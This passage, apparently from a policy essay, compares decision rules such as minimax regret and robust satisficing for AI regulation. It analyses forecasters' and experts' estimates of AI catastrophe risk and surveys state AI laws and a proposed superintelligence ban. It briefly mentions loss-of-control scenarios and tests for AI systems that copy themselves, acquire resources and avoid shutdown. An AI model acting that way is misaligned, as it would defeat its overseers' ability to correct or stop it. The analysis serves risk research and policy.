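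Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the claim about what restrictions would do and rely on the burden of proof. In their view, people who want to limit freedom must justify their estimates, while opponents don't have to show that the risk is low. This argument is most convincing when the people who take a risk are the ones who would suffer from it. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who never agreed to the technology, and they could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Tokson points out that governments also restrict freedom to limit climate change and pandemics without knowing exact probabilities.

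In the running example, when p is 0.1%, safeguards score 1.5 points less than continuing and a pause scores 9.1 points less. Neither helps if the risk is negligible, so a government applying this test to the three policies would continue. It would do so even on the wide interval, where continuing could score −240, because the test uses only the optimistic end. If a policy had to beat continuing at both ends, neither safeguards nor a pause would pass. A government can use the test to identify cheap measures worth adding to any policy, but it is little help in choosing between expensive ones.

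Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, proposes managing the consequences of harm instead of trying to predict it. Risk management assumes that regulators know what could go wrong, but Howell argues that they can't know this for generative AI, because the systems keep changing and people use them in complicated settings. Howell also argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and therefore favours rules for particular uses of AI over general ones, along with means of redress such as insurance.

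This approach suits harms from which people can recover, such as a system wrongly refusing someone a loan. It does much less for a catastrophe, after which there might be no courts to award damages and nobody to receive them. An insurer would also need some estimate of p to set a premium.

### Minimax regret

Officials can also compare policies by how far each might fall short of the best one available. The regret of a policy at a given value of p is

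regret = score of the best policy at p − score of this policy at p

The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 3% | Regret at 25% | Largest, narrow interval | Largest, wide interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 17 | 215 | 17 | 215 |
| Safeguards | 1.5 | 4 | 92 | 4 | 92 |
| Pause | 9.1 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

On the narrow interval, the government chooses safeguards because they are never more than 4 points worse than the best policy. On the wide interval, it pauses. If the bottom of the interval stays at 0.1%, the government switches to a pause when the top passes about 4.3%, compared with 2% under maxmin.

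Minimax regret switches later because it counts the benefits that a pause gives up, which maxmin ignores. Low estimates therefore also affect its choice. It favours a pause when the estimates run from 1% to 4%, but safeguards when they run from 0.1% to 4%. A single high estimate can still determine the choice. In the earlier case of 99 low estimates and one of 25%, minimax regret favours a pause, as maxmin does.

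Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to maximin. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* illustrates the difference with a medical trial. Doctors know what share of patients an established drug cures, but a new drug might cure any share. Before the trial, they must decide how its results will affect what they prescribe. Under maximin, they keep prescribing the established drug however well the new one does, because a worse drug could still do well in the trial by luck. Minimax regret is close to the rule of prescribing whichever drug has the higher observed cure rate.

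Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends minimax regret for public policy when planners have no credible probabilities. If a policy's largest possible regret is small, it does almost as well as the best one whatever the truth is. Manski also shows that a planner who follows this rule and doesn't know which of two treatments is better will give each to some of the population. This avoids giving everyone the inferior treatment, which would be the worst mistake.

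A government can't easily diversify its AI policy in this way. On the narrow interval, a lottery with a 78% chance of safeguards and a 22% chance of a pause reduces the largest regret from 4, the figure for safeguards alone, to about 3.1. But the whole country then gets whichever policy is drawn, whereas a divided population of patients gets both drugs. Pausing half of all AI developers might not halve the danger, because one of the others could cause a catastrophe alone.

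Planners can still use probabilities where they have good ones. In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain numbers within each economic model but assigns no probabilities to the models themselves. It then identifies the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models, and finds that allowing for disagreement between them favours faster emissions cuts.

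### How an extra option can change the choice

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can let an option nobody chooses affect the choice between the others. Suppose the government could also race by subsidising AI companies and removing existing rules. This would raise the benefit to 28 but triple the risk, giving a score of 28 − 3000p. On the narrow interval, the results are as follows.

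| Policy | Score at 0.1% | Score at 3% | Largest regret without race | Largest regret with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 25 | −62 | – | 59 |
| Continue | 9 | −20 | 17 | 17 |
| Safeguards | 7.5 | −7 | 4 | 17.5 |
| Pause | −0.1 | −3 | 9.1 | 25.1 |

The government adopts safeguards when racing isn't an option but continues when it is, although racing has by far the largest regret and nothing about safeguards has changed. Once racing is possible, continuing isn't the best policy at any value of p, because racing beats it below 0.9% and safeguards beat it above 0.4%. A lobbyist who opposed safeguards could therefore benefit from proposing a reckless policy. Neither expected value nor maxmin has this problem, since both give each policy a value that doesn't depend on the others.

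One defence is that a lost opportunity is a real loss. If racing would have been worth 25 points, a government that adopted safeguards gave up 17.5 of them, and it may be right to care about that. But this doesn't explain why the option of racing should make continuing better than adopting safeguards, when the government won't race either way.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation defend the use of regret on more practical grounds, arguing that officials want to choose strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, think it matters more that irrelevant options don't affect the choice. They are right if the aim is to find the best policy, but regret may still be a good guide to what officials will have to answer for afterwards.

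### Good enough across the widest range

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest shortfall from the best policy, across all cases, is smallest. Under robust satisficing, which is less demanding, the chooser decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011, *What Makes A Good Decision?*). In the running example, the choice depends on the lowest score the government will accept.

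| Lowest acceptable score | Continue is acceptable up to | Safeguards are acceptable up to | Pause is acceptable up to | Choice on the wide interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.3% | 0.2% | never | Continue |
| 0 | 1% | 1.6% | never | Safeguards |
| −10 | 2% | 3.6% | 10% | Pause |

A government that insists on keeping most of the benefits of AI will continue, while one that mainly wants to avoid disaster will pause. With a threshold of −10, safeguards and a pause are both acceptable at every value of p in the narrow interval, so the government needs another reason to choose between them. Officials who couldn't defend a single value of p would now have to defend a threshold. They may find this easier, because a threshold expresses what they want, and voters can argue about that without expertise in AI.

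Lempert and colleagues usually call a policy "good enough" if it has low regret, so adding an option can change which policies qualify. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold like those in the table. They also think regret is the wrong standard for catastrophes. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but a policy that led to it would have no regret.

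Mogensen and Thorstad also argue, by analogy with elections, that a government should count the probability functions under which a policy is good enough, rather than those under which it is best. Each probability function in the credal set is a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the mixture, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax will win with 40%. This can't happen if people vote for every policy they find acceptable. Since officials can divide almost any policy into several versions, a rule that counts only first choices would give arbitrary results. They concede that some other voting method might work better, without needing a threshold.

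A harder problem is deciding which range is widest. Suppose the government accepts any policy with a regret of 2 or less. On the wide interval, safeguards qualify when p is between 0.1% and 2.5%, and a pause qualifies when p is between 1.5% and 25%. The pause covers far more percentage points. But safeguards cover the wider range in proportional terms, because the highest value of p at which they qualify is 25 times the lowest, compared with about 17 times for the pause. Counting every percentage point equally looks very much like giving every value of p the same probability, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

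Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if no member of the credal set is the "true" probability function, then measuring how many members approve of a policy is different from assigning probabilities to those members. They aren't sure this works, because people who use these methods often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests there is a right answer. Analysts also can't give this reply when they count possible futures instead of probability functions, since exactly one future will happen. The earlier table avoids the problem because every acceptable range starts at 0.1%, so the longest range contains the others on any scale.

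### Testing policies against many possible futures

Robust satisficing comes from research on decisions under deep uncertainty, where people can describe several plausible futures but can't agree how likely each one is. One of the main methods is robust decision making, developed at RAND. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explains that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times under different assumptions and look for the conditions in which each policy fails.

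Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study by Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. The model simulated people with different preferences choosing how to use energy. Robalino and Lempert found 1,611 combinations of assumptions that fitted the data. They then varied the five assumptions that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret. Using the tax and subsidies together did better than the tax alone when severe climate damage and certain departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. A government could use this result without settling on exact probabilities for either. In the last step of the method, analysts search the remaining assumptions for cases in which the recommended policy fails.

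*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI. Mengesha and colleagues note that influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. They therefore ask what a government must be able to do in many different crises, rather than which crisis is most likely.

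The researchers wrote scenarios for four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each danger, they varied three features of the scenarios, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then judged whether a given government ability would help in each scenario, whether it could have harmful side effects, and whether anything could replace it. They had time to rate only 13 of 65 abilities and regard the results as preliminary.

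Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule, so a government could invest in both before agreeing on how cautious to be. The ranking changed when the researchers counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system met it in 32%, more than any other ability.

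The scenarios have no probabilities, but counting them gives each one equal weight. Adding more cyberattack scenarios could raise the ranking of whatever helps against cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this bias by covering every combination of the features they chose. But when several scenarios fitted the same combination, they kept the more severe ones, which probably makes emergency powers look more useful.

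### Laws that help at many levels of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some measures to help whatever happens with AI, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends similar measures, including evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research, but warns that many preparations may not be ready if human-level AI arrives within a few years.

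Three American states have passed laws of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents within 15 days and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage serious risks. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

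These laws could be useful even if p is close to zero, because reports and audits can also uncover fraud, security flaws and other ordinary failures. They cost large companies relatively little and don't stop anyone from developing AI. But they might not be enough if p is high. Suppose such laws cut the probability of catastrophe under continue by a tenth and cost nothing. At 0.1%, the score for continue would rise from 9 to 9.1. At 25%, it would rise from −240 to −215, still 190 points below a pause. The laws would have to remove 86% of the risk to make continuing as good as a pause at 25%.

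Publishing a framework or reporting an incident is unlikely to have such a large effect unless somebody acts on the information. In the scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues studied, responding to some losses of control required as many as 12 of the 13 rated abilities, none of which had a substitute. The abilities needed only in the most extreme scenarios all involved containing, for example, computing power, models or infrastructure. A government could create the legal authority and technical means for containment now and use them only if evidence of danger emerged. This would cost far less than a pause if p is low, and passing a law in advance would answer part of Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about emergency decrees. They could still object that a power to shut down AI systems is open to abuse, even if the systems are harmless.

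## Does disagreement about AI risk show noise or ambiguity?

Every rule discussed so far needs a number or an interval for p, and both come from people who disagree. If most of their disagreement is forecasting error, a government can average their estimates and act on the result. If they disagree because they have different ideas of how the world works, the average may not mean much, and the government has more reason to keep an interval. Forecasters have argued about AI risk in organised studies since 2022, and these studies provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

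### What forecasters and researchers have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor report the forecasts of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A quarter of them gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures very close to zero.

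*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a follow-up that the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. At the start, the sceptics' median was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%. The wide interval in the running example uses these two figures as its ends.

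The question in that study was about existential catastrophe, which included both extinction and a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems held all the power while billions of people lived comfortably would not count.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One version of a question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer among the 1,321 people who responded to this version was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, with a median of 10% for one version and 5% for the others.

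The newest surveys ask about a less severe event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers from May and June, the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In September, four leading AI models forecast a similar event for the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

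| Who answered | Year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.10% |
| Concerned group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
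| Experts | 2026 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models | 2026 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 12.3% |

Well-known individuals differ even more. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" above 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. The article also misstates Hubinger's deadline as 2030.

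### One right answer or several models of the world

Suppose the evidence supports one value of p, and let θ be its log odds, meaning the logarithm of the odds of catastrophe. (On this scale, estimating the odds at ten times too high is as large an error as estimating them at ten times too low.) Forecaster i reports

xᵢ = θ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is that person's error. If the errors are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of σ², the average of n reports has an expected squared error of σ²/n. This shrinks as 1/n, so the typical error shrinks as 1/√n.

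This account is compatible with a very wide range of estimates. If the estimates from the tournament's AI experts follow a bell curve in log odds, their quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 3. The highest and lowest of 100 such estimates would then typically differ by a factor of nearly 3 million in odds. But if the experts' errors were independent, the average would typically be within a factor of about 1.35 of the right odds, and a government could safely use it.

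Forecasters who read the same papers and talk to the same people probably share some of their errors. Write each error as c + uᵢ, where c is the same for everyone and has variance τ², and uᵢ is independent with variance σ². The average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of τ² + σ²/n, which never falls below τ² however many people the government consults. If the shared part makes up a fifth of each person's error variance, the average of 100 forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of five with independent errors. Comparing the forecasts doesn't reveal τ², because a shared error moves them all by the same amount.

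Forecasters might also be using different models of the world. Someone with model k reports mₖ plus an individual error, and the average of many reports approaches

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

where wₖ is the share of forecasters who use model k. These shares depend on whom the organisers invite. If eleven people say 0.1% and eleven say 25%, averaging their log odds gives 1.8%. Replacing one sceptic with another concerned forecaster raises this to 2.3%, which is enough to change the best policy in the running example from safeguards to a pause. And since neither model implies anything close to 1.8%, it is unclear what that figure estimates.

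Forecasters may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same probabilities can't disagree once their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful. People who start from different probabilities can disagree indefinitely without either side making a mistake in reasoning.

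If disagreement about AI risk comes from independent mistakes or private evidence, discussion should bring people's estimates closer together, and forecasters with good track records should largely agree. If it comes from models that make similar predictions for the next few years but different ones for 2100, neither has to happen, and settling a few short-term questions would not reduce the disagreement much.

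### What happened when the two sides talked

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. The 2023 study gave the two sides eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The discussion did not cause all of this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

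Unfamiliarity with the arguments may still explain some disagreement in the wider field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. But worried people have more reason to study the subject, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. The sceptics in the 2023 study remained sceptical after becoming familiar with the arguments.

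Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those whose answers should be known by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

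The two groups' more basic assumptions were harder to test. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so extinction within decades was unlikely. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when large mammals disappeared after humans reached new continents. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

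Yet the groups agreed about much of the future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their median probabilities were 30% and 40% for a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Much of the 250-fold gap therefore reflects disagreement about how soon things will go wrong and how badly, which looks much more like a difference between models than random error.

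### Whether track records show whom to trust

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so the results gave little reason to trust either the high or the low estimates.

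On short-term questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, presumably because some of their errors cancelled out. But averaging can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, and both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

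The experts' forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters'. Across four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. This is some evidence against expecting slow progress, but the four results are closely related. The sceptics in the 2023 study also already expected very capable AI by 2100. They doubted that it would cause a catastrophe soon, and success at mathematics is little evidence about that.

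Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't show that a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare disasters. Two forecasters each know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

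The numbers are this large partly because common events outweigh rare ones and partly because the forecasters answer different questions. If the two forecasters answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough. If all the questions were about rare events, far fewer would be enough. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of this would be only about 5%, so the forecaster has probably been exaggerating. So a tournament could in principle detect exaggeration. The greater difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that nobody can find 300 settled questions that resemble an AI catastrophe.

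They also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. If a forecaster is unsure whether a probability is 0.1% or 3%, the expected penalty under the logarithmic score is about 2.8 times as large for answering 0.1% when 3% is right as for the opposite mistake. But a forecaster who can assign weights to the two figures does best by reporting their weighted average, so only one who can't has a reason to favour the higher figure. In any case, the tournament rewarded long-range forecasts for predicting other people's answers, because nobody could wait until 2100 to score them.

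### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests that some of the disagreement comes from asking for a single probability. In his example, you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six faces, so the evidence supports a star only to degree 1/6. You also know that two faces are blank, so the chance could be as high as 4/6.

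Lohn calls the 1/6 belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the 4/6 plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. He represents an expert's view by three numbers that add up to 1: C for certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N for certainty that there won't, and I for ignorance. Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C/(C + N)

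With these formulas, two groups can have equal evidence for catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250.

| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the groups differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe. Lohn made up the numbers to show that this is possible, and thinks that the real groups probably also disagreed about the evidence for one. (He once describes their forecasts as being about extinction, but they were about existential catastrophe.)

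The 250-fold gap in the example depends on a probability formula that leaves out ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would reduce the gap to twofold, with about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group. If a government instead took belief and plausibility as the ends of a credal interval, it would pause under maxmin even on the sceptics' figures, because their plausibility of 50% is far above 2%. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility don't always work as bounds on a probability. He also expects high ignorance to produce alarming plausibility figures that could lead to more aggressive policies.

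Combining experts' judgments is also a problem because the result depends on the rule used. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain of none, while another is 20% certain and 80% certain. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on none. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 3% and plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the other figures by 0.71 so they add up to 1, which makes both belief and plausibility 4.2%.

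The results change again if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, or if an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
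| Certainty, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

In the first row, Dempster's rule turns 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it assumes that the experts have independent evidence and treats any figure below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. But if both experts had started at 1% and independent evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, a Bayesian combining that evidence would get about 81%. If the experts had instead read the same articles, Lohn would recommend logarithmic pooling, which is the geometric mean of odds from earlier and gives about 17%.

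Lohn accepts that the choice between combination rules is a serious weakness and that some rules can give paradoxical answers. Lotfi Zadeh's paradox, the best known, is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to a future without harm and 1% to a moderate disaster, while another assigns 99% to extinction and 1% to a moderate disaster. Dempster's rule assigns 100% to a moderate disaster, because it is the only outcome that both experts consider possible.

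He also admits that belief and plausibility are attempts to put numbers on something nobody can measure, and that forecasters have had less practice with them than with probabilities. He advises officials to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

### Why the spread may exaggerate the ambiguity

Some of the disagreement in published estimates comes from asking different questions. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. MIT's experts could count $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, but the tournament's definition required the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. Estimates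 also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events, their median estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million.

Both groups in the 2023 study answered the same question, so different definitions can't explain the gap between them, but selection can explain its size. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so 0.10% and 25% don't represent the views of a typical sceptical expert and a typical worried one. Less deliberate selection can also have a large effect. Before a debate on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience gave an average estimate of 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, where researchers had averaged 16.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers,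 and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

A credal interval based on the highest and lowest estimates also tends to widen as more people answer. If the tournament's AI experts are typical, independent errors alone would make the highest and lowest of ten estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000 in odds, and the highest and lowest of a hundred by a factor of nearly 3 million. It would be strange for a government to become more uncertain just because it consulted more people. Using quartiles avoids this but doesn't rule out any of the three policies, because the middle half of the AI experts' estimates, from 0.25% to 12%, includes both switching points in the running example, 0.4% and 2%.

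A Bayesian can also weight the rival models and keep a precise credence. Having two models doesn't mean the weights are arbitrary, just as having two suspects doesn't stop a detective from thinking one is more likely to be guilty.

It is hard to say how the weights should be chosen. The obvious basis is track record, but neither side has a better one so far, and weeks of discussion didn't convince either group that the other's assumptions were better. These failures are better evidence of ambiguity than the disagreement itself, because they suggest that officials lack the information they need to choose weights. Someone who thinks a rational person can always choose weights would not accept this argument, and a survey can't show whether they are right.

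### When agreement hides ambiguity

If you asked a hundred people about the untested coin from the first section, nearly all would probably say 50%, but their agreement wouldn't mean that anyone knew the coin's bias. Forecasts of AI risk could agree for equally poor reasons, especially now that later forecasters can easily copy published medians. The steady 5% in three of the four AI Impacts questions may reflect a considered view or just be a convenient figure for "unlikely but worth worrying about".

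AI models have a similar problem. For 2050, the highest of the four models' estimates was only five times the lowest, a much smaller gap than between the two human groups. But the models have learned from much of the same text, including the human surveys, so they may share errors that comparing their estimates can't reveal.

Even if all experts adopted the average view, a good deal of uncertainty about AI progress would remain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts for ranges as well as best guesses. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

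### Conflicting experts and vague ones

Suppose one expert puts p at 0.1% and another puts it at 3%, or both say p is between 0.1% and 3%. A government could adopt the narrow interval in either case. But in experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people generally preferred vague sources who agreed over precise sources who contradicted each other, even when the information was equivalent, and that they considered the contradictory sources less credible.

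Professional insurers react to the difference too. In a 2011 study, Laure Cabantous and colleagues found that American insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when they knew it. When experts disagreed, insurers charged more for floods and hurricanes, but less for fires, than when experts agreed on a range.

The difference between the two cases also matters under some decision rules. When both experts accept the whole range, they accept the values between 0.4% and 2%, where safeguards are the best policy. When one says 0.1% and the other says 3%, neither accepts those values. If the government includes only the experts' own two estimates in its credal set, E-admissibility rules out safeguards, because continuing is best at 0.1% and pausing is best at 3%. Maxmin and minimax regret each give the same answer in both cases, because here they depend only on the ends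 of the interval. A government that follows E-admissibility should therefore think carefully before adding the values between two conflicting estimates, as the usual requirement that credal sets be convex would make it do.

### How the range might narrow

The easiest way to improve the surveys would be to use the same definition and deadline in each, and to ask separately about the speed of AI progress. In the 2026 expert survey, the median for 2100 rises from 2% under slow progress to 10% under rapid progress. If two experts differ fivefold only because they expect different speeds, their estimates may converge over the next few years. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, allowing a better test of whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views about long-term risk.

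In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make progress without waiting for disasters, based on a method from terrorism insurance. An American government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write equally detailed scenarios for AI. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and officials would use the combined results.

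Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model divides possible disasters into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of scenario writing moves some disasters out of the last group. The expected loss from a kind of disaster is its expected number of occurrences multiplied by the average damage, so an analyst who relies only on past events will estimate zero loss from every new kind. Carpenter and colleagues find that their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone, under reasonable assumptions about its costs. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which should help because a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable.

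The terrorism example supports only part of the proposal, because insurers in it estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that is. For human extinction, the damage is easier to describe than the probability, and underwriters would have no more data about the probability than the superforecasters had. New scenarios could also widen the range at first by revealing dangers that nobody had considered.

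The method is more promising for smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If several such events happen, underwriters can compare their estimates with the results. They would learn less about p, unless catastrophes begin in the same way as smaller accidents.

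## Ambiguity about what a pause or safety spending would do

Even a government that knew p exactly would have to judge how much of the danger its policies could remove. The running example assumes that safeguards halve the risk and that a pause cuts it to a tenth. Nobody has such figures for real policies, and people who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether a pause would help. This uncertainty matters most for cautious governments. Maxmin and similar rules tend to favour strong action when only the danger is uncertain, but they can favour doing very little when it is unclear whether the action works.

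### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent American proposal for a pause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could lead to 20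 years in prison.

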